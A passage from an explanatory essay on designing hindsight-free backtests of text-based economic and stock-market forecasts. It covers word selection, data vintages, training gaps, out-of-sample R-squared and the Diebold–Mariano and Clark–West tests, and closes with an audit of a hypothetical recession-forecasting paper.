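Here $y_{t+h}$ is growth $h$ quarters after quarter $t$, and $x_{jt}$ is the count of word $j$ in quarter $t$. The second sum penalizes nonzero coefficients, and a large enough $\lambda$ sets most of them to exactly zero. The words whose coefficients remain nonzero form the dictionary for that date. The forecaster must choose $\lambda$ from past data too.

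Lima and colleagues used GDP figures as they stood at the time and found that their predictors improved growth forecasts by a statistically significant margin. However, the Federal Reserve minutes they used may have let in later information. They assign to each quarter all the minutes "from that quarter", but until 2005 the Federal Reserve published each meeting's minutes only after the next meeting. If the study dated minutes by meeting rather than by publication, a forecast from early January 2000 would include a December discussion that the public could not read until February.

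Kalamara and colleagues kept the words fixed and let their weights change. They combined several existing dictionaries into a list of 9,660 words and short phrases, of which 8,030 occur in their newspapers. Each month, they fitted a model to the previous 36 months of word counts and used it to forecast the British economy three, six and nine months ahead. They assumed the forecaster had the current month's newspapers but only the previous month's economic data.

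Researchers often adjust a word's count for how common the word is across the whole archive, so the adjustment includes the word's future popularity. Kalamara and colleagues adjusted counts using only articles from the same day. They also standardised series using a mean and standard deviation calculated from past and present data.

A simple regression on the latest available GDP figure had a typical error of 1.19 when forecasting GDP three months ahead. Adding word counts from the Daily Mail and using a neural network reduced this to 0.80, or by about a third. Against a stronger benchmark that summarised 33 economic series, the improvements for GDP, unemployment and inflation were up to 30%.

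The team tried 486 combinations of six models, nine targets, three horizons and three newspapers. Of these, 86 beat the harder benchmark at the 10% significance level, whereas useless text would produce about 24 by luck. The neural network produced 36 of the 86, from 81 combinations. But these successes are not independent, because most of the improvement in the GDP forecasts came during the 2008 crisis.

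Many of the dictionaries were compiled after that crisis, but hindsight probably biases this test less than it would a test with a short word list. A later dictionary can add "write-downs" to the 9,660 terms, but the model gives the word weight only if it helped prediction in the 36 months before the forecast. The list's breadth protects the test because its compilers didn't control which terms the model would use.

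In this study the lasso seemed to put no weight on the text. The neural network and ridge regression did best. Ridge replaces $|\beta_j|$ with $\beta_j^2$ in the penalty and so gives many words a small weight. With only 36 months of data, an algorithm may fail to identify the few words that matter but still gain from the average movement of many. The minutes that Lima and colleagues used have a narrower vocabulary than newspapers, which may make it easier to find a few predictive words.

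### Topic models on a moving window

A topic model can group words without a list, but re-estimating it at every date creates a practical problem. The model treats each article as a mixture of topics:

$$P(\text{word } w \text{ in article } a) = \sum_k \theta_{ak}\,\phi_{kw}$$

A topic model estimates from the text the share $\theta_{ak}$ of article $a$ that belongs to topic $k$, and the probability $\phi_{kw}$ of word $w$ within that topic. Topics are numbered arbitrarily, so topic 7 might be about banks in January and about football when the model is re-estimated in February. The topic about banks might also split in two. A forecaster then has no continuous series to put into a regression, which is why Kalamara and colleagues left topic models out of their comparison.

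Seed words offer a way around the problem. The researcher names a few words for each topic, and the algorithm builds the rest of the topic from words that occur with them. Mai and Pukthuanthong (2021), in *Economic Narratives and Market Outcomes*, did this with seven million New York Times articles covering 150 years. They wanted to know whether the popular stories that the economist Robert Shiller describes in a 2019 book, such as financial panics and property booms, predict stock returns. The steps were:

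1. They chose seed words for ten stories, mostly from Shiller's book, and allowed one further topic without seeds.
2. They estimated the model using only the previous ten years of articles.
3. They calculated how much of each article concerned each story and averaged the results by month.
4. They moved the window forward and repeated the estimation.

The moving window keeps later articles out of the topics and lets each topic's vocabulary change with the language. "Panic" was the most useful topic, and more coverage of it predicted higher returns. Forecasts based on it had a squared error 0.28% lower than forecasts of the historical average return over the whole test period, and 1.41% lower since 2000. Gains of this size are normal for monthly stock returns, which are very hard to predict.

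The seed words are the weak point because they come from a 2019 list that no forecaster in 1930 could have used. Mai and Pukthuanthong reply that a word has no effect on the topics if it does not occur in the window, so "great depression" and "bitcoin" could not influence the results before people used those terms. This answers the objection for new terms but not for old words such as "panic", "crisis" and "fear", because Shiller already knew which stories had mattered when he wrote the book. Mai and Pukthuanthong also widened "Panic" to include war, international tension and epidemics. They justify this by citing earlier research on rare disasters, mostly wars, but they were writing in 2021, so hindsight could also have influenced their choice.

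They also made forecasts by counting the seed words alone, and these were much less accurate. Both methods use the same seeds, so hindsight in the individual words cannot explain the difference, which must come from what the algorithm learned from the previous ten years. Hindsight in the choice of stories could still raise the accuracy of both methods. A researcher could check for this by taking themes from an economics book of the 1920s and testing them on the years since.

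### A word list for January 2007

Suppose a researcher wants to test how well a word count could have predicted, on 31 January 2007, whether the United States would be in recession a year later. The table shows what the researcher may use to build the word list and the forecasting rule.

| Material | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard IV-4 dictionary | Yes | Decades old by 2007 |
| All the risks in the CSFI's 2006 survey of bankers | Yes | Published in 2006 |
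| Only "credit risk" and "derivatives" from that survey | No | The researcher knows they came true |
| OECD reports up to the end of 2006 | Yes | Already published |
| Financial dictionaries of 2011 and 2017 | No | Did not exist |
| Volatility terms of Baker and colleagues | No | Chosen in 2018 using data to 2015 |
| Google search volumes | No | Not reliably available until August 2008 |
| Suggestions from a current language model | No | Trained on accounts of the crisis |

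The researcher can now build the list in the following steps.

Candidate terms should come from whole sources: every word in Harvard IV-4, every risk in the bankers' survey, and every term that passes a fixed frequency rule in the OECD reports. The 2005 edition of Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance* discussed house prices and is early enough to use, but choosing it from all the economics books of 2005 because it turned out to be right would be hindsight selection. A point-in-time language model with a cutoff before 2007 could suggest more terms.

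The text can include only articles published up to 31 January 2007, from newspapers that a subscriber could have searched then. This excludes HSBC's warning of losses on American subprime loans, which came a week later.

**A backtest should remove rare words using past text only.** Kalamara and colleagues use "sub-prime" to show why this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule keeps terms found in at least 0.1% of articles, and that "sub-prime" occurs in 40 of the 300,000 articles published through 2006 and 2,000 of the 200,000 published since. The rule would keep the word if applied to the whole archive (0.41%), but drop it if applied to the text available in January 2007 (0.013%).

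**The forecaster scores the candidates on known outcomes.** Because the NBER's average delay is about seven months, the forecaster could be reasonably sure only about months up to mid-2006. Each forecast looks a year ahead, so the latest article that can help set the weights dates from mid-2005. A word that became common in 2006 can affect the January forecast only if it already had a weight from earlier data.

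The researcher should choose terms by a rule, such as keeping the 30 best or keeping all of them with small weights. They should set the rule before looking at the forecasts, then run it at every origin in the test and save the result. Adjusting the rule until the results for January 2007 look good would bring the hindsight back.

The resulting list would probably be disappointing, because an archive that starts in 1985 contains only two recessions before 2007, those of 1990 and 2001. If a useless word again has a 20% chance of being unusually frequent before each one, 400 of every 10,000 such words will appear to have predicted both. If the researcher also requires normal levels in 16 calm years, about 11 will still pass. The researcher could not use the data to distinguish those 11 from a word that really warns of recessions.

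### What strict rules cost

Early forecasts in a strict test use little data, so the selection of terms is partly luck. Suppose the daily change in searches for a term has a true correlation of −0.05 with stock returns. Its expected t-statistic is only about −0.6 after six months, when many useless terms will rank above it, and about −2.2 after seven and a half years. A recursive method can therefore do badly at first even if it would work well today, and its average score over the whole test understates how well it can do with a longer history.

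Lists also change from one date to the next, which makes the forecasts harder to explain. A list's stability mostly reflects how much data two selections share, so a stable list doesn't show that the method has found the right words. If all 118 FEARS candidates were useless and the days independent, about 18 of the first 30 terms would remain after the second ranking. After seven years, about 26 of the 30 would remain each time, because half a year of new data adds little to the total.

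A short moving window adapts faster but can leave rare events out of the data. The 36 months before January 2007 included no American recession, so a model fitted to them would have had no example of one. Kalamara and colleagues' models still did best during the crisis, perhaps because they could adapt quickly to the new relation between words and growth once it had begun. That would help a central bank estimate how deep a downturn will be, but it would not warn the bank before the downturn starts.

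Strict methods are also slow to pick up new subjects. In Baker and colleagues' index, trade policy hardly mattered to market volatility for two decades, then became a leading topic during the US-China trade dispute that began in 2018. An algorithm choosing words in 2016 would probably have dropped "tariff". A fixed list of general words such as "risk" and "uncertain" handles new subjects better because journalists use these words for almost any kind of trouble, but a forecaster can't use the list to identify what the trouble is.

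The right amount of word selection therefore depends on how many outcomes are available to learn from. Daily returns provide thousands, enough to choose the words again every six months. With only a handful of recessions, a forecaster will usually do better using a broad, old word list and simple weights than an algorithm that searches for the best words.

A strict backtest can also underrate a good forecaster. An attentive reader might have added "subprime" to the keyword list in February 2007, after the news from HSBC, long before any rule based on past recessions would have. But a researcher today cannot reconstruct that decision fairly, because there were other alarming stories that month and the researcher already knows which one became famous. Someone forecasting live can add the word that day and record why.

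## What a pseudo-out-of-sample test requires

In a pseudo-out-of-sample test, the researcher either makes each choice afresh at every forecast origin, using only that date's information set, or fixes it before the test begins. This applies to the data, the scaling, the estimation window and the benchmark as well as the word list. Hindsight can affect any of these choices, so a backtest can be unsound even if its word list was built only from old sources.

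### The loop

Starting with the earliest forecast origin, the researcher works through these steps:

1. Assemble the text, economic data and past outcomes that a forecaster could have had on that date.
2. Choose the words from that material.
3. Scale the counts using only past and present values.
4. Tune any settings, such as the number of words to keep.
5. Estimate the forecasting rule.
6. Make the forecast and store it with the word list and settings.
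7. Move to the next origin and start again.

The researcher scores the forecasts only after making the forecast from the last origin. Someone who checks the scores along the way may notice that the 2007 forecasts were poor, change the rule and start again, which turns the test period into training data.

Every step that learns from data, including routine preparation such as scaling, should be repeated at each forecast date using only the data available by then. Suppose a forecaster warns of a recession when the monthly count of "financial crisis" is more than two standard deviations above its average. Up to mid-2002 the count has averaged 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and it then rises to 17. That is 2.3 standard deviations above average, so the forecaster gives a warning, which turns out to be false. Over the whole archive to 2026, the average is 16 and the standard deviation is 12,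 because of the very high counts of 2008. If a researcher scales with these later figures, a count of 17 no longer triggers a warning but a count of 45 in late 2007 still does, so the backtest omits the false alarm and keeps the correct warning. Scaling makes no difference in an ordinary regression re-estimated at each forecast date, because the coefficient adjusts to the units. It matters for fixed thresholds and for methods such as the lasso, which penalise large coefficients.

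Even the direction of a bet can come from past data. In *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios*, the investor subtracts a predictor's average to date, reverses the position if trading on that predictor has lost money so far, and scales the position by the volatility of the strategy's returns up to that month.

To tune a setting inside the loop, the researcher runs a smaller backtest within the past data. At the January 2007 origin, for example, they could forecast earlier dates whose outcomes were already known, using 10, 30 and 100 words, and then keep the number that worked best. Choosing among the three by their final scores would be data snooping.

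Two checks catch many programming mistakes. The researcher can delete everything dated after an origin and rerun the program, which should give the same forecast for that origin. They can also replace either the text data or the target with random numbers, as Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed recommend. If the backtest still performs well, the program contains a mistake. Random word counts also expose a program that selects words using the whole sample, since some random series will seem to predict the target. Neither check detects a phrase the researcher typed in from memory.

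Many studies do not even report that their training data came before their test data. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 tests of AI trading agents and found that 50 reported this. Some of the other 30 may also have kept the dates in order, because the reviewers counted unclear reporting as missing.

### Data and text as they stood

At each forecast origin, the researcher needs the data vintage available that day, including past outcomes as published at the time. They should also decide beforehand which version of the outcome to score against. Someone who scores growth forecasts against both the first official estimate and the latest one, then reports the better score, has had two chances to succeed. Revisions also affect the significance tests. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data*, derived versions of the tests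 that account for revisions.

The date on a text can also be misleading. Xia and colleagues warn that a news item's timestamp often gives its publication time, not the time a trading system could have received it. Companies sometimes revise reports after publication, so an archive may hold a corrected text under the original date.

Google Trends fails these requirements for early forecast dates. Google launched it in May 2006, so nobody could have used it to make a forecast in 2005. Google updated it irregularly at first and added nothing between November 2006 and March 2007, so a forecaster in February 2007 would have had no search data more recent than the previous autumn. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed date reliable access from August 2008, but they still consider earlier data useful for calibrating a strategy. This is reasonable because a forecaster in 2010 could download the figures for 2005.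 The forecast origins must therefore fall after August 2008, but the training data can start earlier.

The numbers have also changed since then. Until 2012, Google Trends gave decimals with margins of error, but it now gives whole numbers from 0 to 100. Suppose searches for a word stood at 20 for three weeks, then rose to 24. If a later peak is ten times the old one, Google rescales these values to 2 and 2.4 and rounds both to 2. A trader following the "debt" rule at the time would have sold after the rise, but a trader applying the same rule to today's download would buy. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by downloading shorter, overlapping periods and joining them.

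Google also calculates the figures from a random sample of searches and draws a new sample each day, according to *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025). The same paper cites a report that a sampling change in January 2022 raised the reported volumes, so an apparent increase in interest that year may be false. *A Dynamic Linear Model to Forecast Hotel Registrations in Puerto Rico* (2015) contrasts Google Trends, where the values for all dates change, with economic data, where agencies revise mainly the recent figures. A researcher can therefore recover the Google Trends figures as they stood on an earlier date only if someone saved them.

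*The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* measures how much the sample can matter by estimating new cases of severe respiratory illness in Brazil from the same pandemic-related search terms, downloaded on eight different days. The typical error ranged from 901 to 1,341 cases a day across the eight samples. A researcher could therefore improve a backtest considerably by downloading several samples and keeping the best, without changing the keywords. Averaging the eight samples gave an error of 889, slightly lower than any single sample's. But a backtest that uses such an average assumes that the forecaster also spent several days collecting samples.

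The test should also use only methods that existed at the forecast date. Tibshirani published the lasso in 1996, so nobody could have used it in 1990. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed call the use of later methods "tool bias" and think it partly explains why backtests often look better in the 1980s and 1990s than after 2003. Few researchers would give up modern methods for this reason, but they can report separately how well a method performed after its publication.

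### A gap before the forecast

When a forecast covers a long period, the most recent months cannot serve as training data because their outcomes are still unknown. Suppose a model forecasts in January 2007 whether a recession will begin within 24 months. The correct label for December 2006 is "yes", but it depends on what happened over the next two years. If the researcher trains on every month before January 2007, the model learns to associate a keyword count like December's with a coming recession. January's count is probably very similar, so December's label effectively gives the model the answer for January.

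The last month that the researcher can use is

$$t_{\text{last}} = t - h - d$$

where $t$ is the origin, $h$ is the forecast period and $d$ is the delay before anyone can be sure of the outcome. With 24 months for $h$ and the NBER's average delay of about seven months for $d$, training for the January 2007 forecast has to stop in June 2004.

The researcher should drop every month in the gap, including those whose outcomes are already known. A "yes" is known as soon as a recession is announced, but a "no" remains uncertain until all 24 months have passed. If the researcher kept the known outcomes, the months kept from the gap would all be "yes" months, which would make recessions seem too common in the recent training data.

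### Windows and starting dates

At each forecast origin, the researcher can estimate the rule from all the data so far (an expanding window) or from only the most recent months, such as the last 60 (a rolling window). An expanding window reduces random error, while a rolling window adapts faster when the relation changes.

A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose that a forecaster predicts a series from its past average and that the true average shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations 60 months ago. An expanding window of 240 months is three-quarters out of date, so its average is wrong by $0.75\delta$ plus random error. Relative to the variance of the series, the two windows add the following to the expected squared forecast error:

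$$\text{expanding: } (0.75\,\delta)^2 + \frac{1}{240} \qquad\qquad \text{rolling: } \frac{1}{60}$$

The rolling window is better if the shift is larger than about 0.15 standard deviations. A forecaster at the time would not have known the size or date of the shift, so the researcher cannot use either to choose the window.

Inoue and Rossi warn in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that trying several windows and reporting the best is another form of data snooping. They propose tests that evaluate a forecast over a wide range of window sizes at once. A simpler option is to fix one window in advance and report results for the others alongside it.

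The researcher must also choose the date when training ends and forecasting begins. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in a *Comment* on out-of-sample testing, report that choosing the most favourable date can more than quadruple the false positive rate of a 5% test. Setting the date by a rule that does not depend on the results avoids this. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, start forecasting in 1927, when good monthly data on stock returns become available, or 20 years after a predictor's data begin, whichever is later.

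### The benchmark and the out-of-sample R-squared

A forecast is useful only if it improves on what people could predict without it. For stock returns, the usual benchmark is the average return to date. For growth, it is a regression on past growth. For recessions, the benchmark should at least account for whether the economy is already in one.

Campbell and Thompson measure the improvement with the out-of-sample R-squared:

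$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the actual return, $\hat r_t$ is the forecast from a regression estimated on data up to $t-1$, and $\bar r_t$, the benchmark, is the average return up to $t-1$. A value of 0.01 means the regression's squared error is 1% lower than the benchmark's, and a negative value means the benchmark did better. Campbell and Thompson calculate the average from returns back to 1871, even when the predictor's data start much later. This gives the benchmark an advantage, but investors at the time had those earlier returns too.

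A word with real predictive power can still have a negative out-of-sample R-squared, because the forecaster has to estimate its coefficient. If the word truly explains a share $\rho^2$ of the variance and the forecaster has $n$ months of training data, the expected value is roughly

$$R^2_{OS} \approx \rho^2 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With 240 months and a true share of 0.3%, this comes to about −0.1%. The forecaster would need almost 28 years of data to expect any improvement. In the working-paper version of *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson say that a genuine predictor is quite likely to do badly for an extended period.

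Campbell and Thompson reduce the problem by restricting their forecasts. For the early 1930s, the regression wrongly implied that high earnings relative to share prices predicted low returns. They set such a coefficient to zero, on the grounds that no sensible investor would have believed it. The restrictions never made the results worse and almost always improved them. But Campbell and Thompson describe the expected sign as one "estimated over the full sample", which may involve some hindsight. Before seeing any results, a researcher using word counts should write down whether a rise is good or bad news, with a reason that someone could have given at the first forecast date.

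### The Diebold–Mariano and Clark–West tests

A positive out-of-sample R-squared may be due to luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test for this in 1995. For each date, the researcher subtracts one forecast's squared error from the other's:

$$d_t = e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2, \qquad DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/P}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference over $P$ forecasts, and $\hat V$ measures how much the differences vary. If each forecast looks one month ahead, $\hat V$ can be their ordinary variance. Forecasts made $h$ months ahead overlap, so their errors are related, and the researcher also has to add the covariances $\hat\gamma_j$ between differences $j$ months apart:

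$$\hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

In small samples, this sum can be negative, which leaves no valid test statistic. For example, if $\hat\gamma_0$ is 1 and $\hat\gamma_1$ is −0.6 in a two-month forecast, $\hat V$ is −0.2. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens often at realistic sample sizes. Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, give a version of the test that keeps the correct false positive rate in small samples.

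The Diebold–Mariano test works well for comparing two forecasts from separate sources, such as a word count and a survey of economists. It works poorly when one model contains the other, which is the usual case in text forecasting. For example, the benchmark may be a regression on past growth, and the larger model may be the same regression with a word count added. If the word count has no predictive value, the two models are equally good in principle, but the larger one does worse in practice because estimating the extra coefficient adds noise.

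Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove this handicap. If $\hat y_{1t}$ is the benchmark's forecast and $\hat y_{2t}$ is the larger model's, the difference in squared errors is

$$e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2 = -2e_{1t}(\hat y_{1t}-\hat y_{2t}) - (\hat y_{1t}-\hat y_{2t})^2$$

When the word is useless, the middle term averages about zero, but the last term always counts against the larger model. Clark and West therefore add it back:

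$$f_t = e_{1t}^2 - \left[e_{2t}^2 - (\hat y_{1t}-\hat y_{2t})^2\right]$$

The researcher calculates the t-statistic of the average $f_t$ and compares it with 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. In 48 sets of simulations with useless predictors, a 10% test on the unadjusted difference typically gave false positives less than 1% of the time, so it would also miss many real predictors. The adjusted test gave false positives about 8% of the time.

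A Clark–West test can be significant even when adding the word made the forecasts worse. Suppose the benchmark's average squared error is 4.00, the larger model's is 4.03, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.10. The test subtracts that gap from the larger model's error, giving 3.93, which may be significantly lower than 4.00. If it is, the word probably carries some information, but the forecasts were still less accurate with it (the out-of-sample R-squared is −0.75%). Researchers should report both the Clark–West result and the out-of-sample R-squared.

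Neither test corrects for the number of words tried. That requires a method such as White's reality check.

### Months and events

A 20-year test of monthly recession forecasts has 240 scores but perhaps only two or three recessions. Suppose ten of 100 months precede a recession. A benchmark gives a 10% chance of recession every month, while a text model gives 40% in those ten months and 6% in the rest. The text model's total squared error is 3.9, compared with 9.0 for the benchmark, so its out-of-sample R-squared is 56%. But the ten months account for 89% of the improvement, and if they all precede the same recession, that 89% comes from a single event.

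Treating months as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. If each month's difference in squared error has a correlation $\rho$ with the month before, and this link fades steadily over time, $P$ months are worth about

$$P\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, 240 months are worth about 13, and a t-statistic of 4 falls to 0.9.

The small number of recessions limits what a test can show, and no statistical correction can remove that limit. If a useless word has at best an even chance of beating the benchmark in any one recession, the probability that it does so in all three of three recessions is up to 1/8. A word that beats the benchmark every time would still need five recessions to pass a test at the 5% level. At the rate of US recessions between 1960 and 2000, that takes about 33 years. Recessions in other countries add less evidence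 than the same number of independent events would, because many countries go into recession together.

### The dispute over what such tests prove

A researcher could instead fit one regression to the whole sample and look at the t-statistic for the word. Economists disagree about whether this test or the pseudo-out-of-sample test is more convincing.

*In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002) argues that out-of-sample tests offer no more protection against data mining than in-sample tests. Once a backtest has finished, the researcher knows how well the keyword did and can try another before publishing. The same selection happens without any intention to mislead when several researchers each test a different predictor and only the successful results are published. Both kinds of test then need stricter thresholds, and with those they are equally reliable.

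Inoue and Kilian also argue that out-of-sample tests are more likely to miss real predictors, because splitting the sample leaves less data for the test. For example, if a word has an expected t-statistic of 2.5 over the whole sample, it has an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test. In half the sample, the expected t-statistic is 1.8, and the chance falls to 55%. In their simulations, a one-sided t-test on the whole sample beat every out-of-sample test, even after they adjusted the thresholds to account for choosing between two predictors. The ranking was less clear for two-sided tests. They conclude that economists have probably rejected many good models because of weak out-of-sample results.

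The data-mining argument is correct about choices made outside the loop. If a researcher runs 98 words through the loop one at a time and reports the best, the result needs as much correction as the best of 98 ordinary regressions. But Inoue and Kilian compare tests of predictors chosen before estimation begins. When a program chooses the words again at every origin, the test evaluates the search as well as the chosen words. Even if the program searches 10,000 useless words each time, the words it picks have no expected advantage in the following month. Inoue and Kilian's stricter threshold also can't be applied to a phrase chosen from memory, because nobody knows how many alternatives the researcher rejected.

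Hansen and Timmermann defend out-of-sample tests as a guard against overfitting. Suppose that a model has $k$ useless predictors and that the noise in the target has variance 1. The model reduces the sum of squared errors by $k$ on average on the data used to fit it, but increases the sum by $k$ on average on an equally large set of new data. A useless model can therefore win out of sample only if chance more than offsets this expected increase.

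In one simulation, a model with four useless predictors had a 5% chance of beating the benchmark by a set margin on the data used to fit it. A researcher would need to try all 4,845 combinations of four predictors from a list of 20 to have the same chance on new data.

This protection is much weaker for a forecast that adds a single word count. With one predictor and the corresponding margin, a useless word has about a 0.6% chance of winning on new data. Trying eight independent useless words is enough for a 5% chance that at least one wins, and trying 98, as many as Preis and colleagues did, gives nearly a 50% chance. Hansen and Timmermann also acknowledge that their argument is weaker under the Clark–West test, which removes the handicap.

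In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) questions how economists use his test. He argues that there are simpler and more compelling ways to compare models on the full sample, and that out-of-sample testing is largely a false insurance against overfitting. One full-sample method, the Akaike information criterion, subtracts a penalty for each predictor. The penalty reflects how much better a useless model with $k$ predictors is expected to fit old data than new data, a gap of $2k$, so the researcher can allow for overfitting without setting data aside.

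That works if the researcher knows $k$ and wants to test whether a word is related to the target at all. It does not work for a word chosen in hindsight, since the penalty covers only that word. It also cannot show what a forecaster could have achieved with unrevised data and an older archive. Inoue and Kilian themselves say that out-of-sample tests seem well suited to some real-time problems.

Diebold does see value in out-of-sample forecasts for comparing how models performed in particular historical periods. Hansen and Timmermann similarly note that when relations are unstable, a series of forecasts can show when a method stopped working. Inoue and Kilian, however, argue that out-of-sample tests can miss a relation that held for only part of the sample, while a whole-sample test will detect it given enough data. An economist who wants to know whether searches for "debt" ever predicted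 share prices should therefore prefer the whole sample. But a trader deciding in 2012 whether to use the searches needed to know that the profits had stopped in 2011, and a single t-statistic for 2004 to 2012 would have hidden this.

Researchers can easily report both tests. Hansen and Timmermann recommend doing so and add that good out-of-sample results are more likely to be spurious if the model fits the earlier data poorly.

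### Protection outside the loop

A researcher can run the loop correctly on a phrase chosen in hindsight, so the test also needs safeguards outside the loop. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed suggest holding out part of the data and using it only once, at the end. If the phrase fails and the researcher tries a second one on the same data, the chance of at least one false positive in a 5% test rises to nearly 10%. Holding out 2007 to 2010 offers little protection, because the researcher already knows about the financial crisis when choosing the phrase.

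A registered plan fixes the choices publicly before the test. It should include the full word list, the newspapers, the counting rule, the forecasting rule, the benchmark and the score. If it leaves out the threshold for a warning, for instance, the researcher can still adjust it later. The plan's date proves when it was written, but the researcher may already have known how past events turned out, so registration guards against hindsight much better in forecasts of future events than in tests on past ones.

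The researcher should also have the program record every word and setting tried, since White's reality check needs the results of the failures too.

Live forecasts solve several of these problems because the forecaster can use only the data vintage, search sample and methods available at the time, and cannot know the outcome. To prove later that a forecast was not changed, the forecaster can publish a hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents that would no longer match if anyone edited it. They should also save the downloaded data, since Google Trends may never show the same numbers again. The drawback is the wait for outcomes, which is much longer for recessions than for flu or share prices.

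### Auditing a paper on "financial crisis"

Suppose an economist publishes a paper in 2026 on predicting whether the United States will be in recession 12 months ahead. The predictors are industrial production and the monthly share of newspaper articles containing "financial crisis". The economist re-estimates a probit every month from January 2005 to December 2024 and reports an out-of-sample R-squared of 15% and a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 3.1.

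| Requirement | What the economist did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice | Chose one phrase in 2026 | Fails, and rerunning the loop cannot repair it |
| Text | Searched the archive as it stands in 2026 | Should use only newspapers searchable at each origin |
| Economic data | Used today's industrial production figures | Should use the vintage available at each origin |
| Scaling | Standardised the count over 1990–2025 | Harmless here, because the probit adjusts to the units |
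| Gap | Trained up to the month before each forecast | Should stop 19 months before: 12 for the horizon and about seven for the NBER's delay |
| Window | Tried three and reported the best | Should report all three |
| Start of test | Chose 2005 so that the test would include 2008 | Should use a rule set without looking at the crisis |
| Benchmark | Past share of months in recession | Should also include the current state of the economy and interest rates |
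| Significance test | Diebold–Mariano, treating months as independent | Should use Clark–West and allow for overlapping forecasts |
| Record of trials | None | Should list every phrase and setting tried |

The missing gap between the training data and the forecast date is probably the most damaging fault the economist can repair. In January 2008, the model's training data already include a label for December 2007 that depends on whether the economy was in recession in December 2008. With the gap, the model would have had only the recessions of 1990 and 2001 to learn from.

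The reported statistic of 3.1 would also shrink, to about 0.7 if the monthly differences in squared error have a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next. The Clark–West adjustment would raise it somewhat, though Clark and West warn that some of their results may not carry over to models such as a probit. The test period contains only two recessions, and a pandemic caused the one in 2020. A useless word could have up to a 25% chance of beating the benchmark in both.

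After these repairs, the economist would still have chosen "financial crisis" knowing about 2008. They could rerun the test with every risk from the 2006 bankers' survey, starting the forecasts after the survey was published, and measure how much accuracy remains. They could also register the phrase now, with its counting rule and warning threshold, and publish a forecast every month from January 2027. The original backtest could stay in the paper as a description of how the phrase moved with past recessions.
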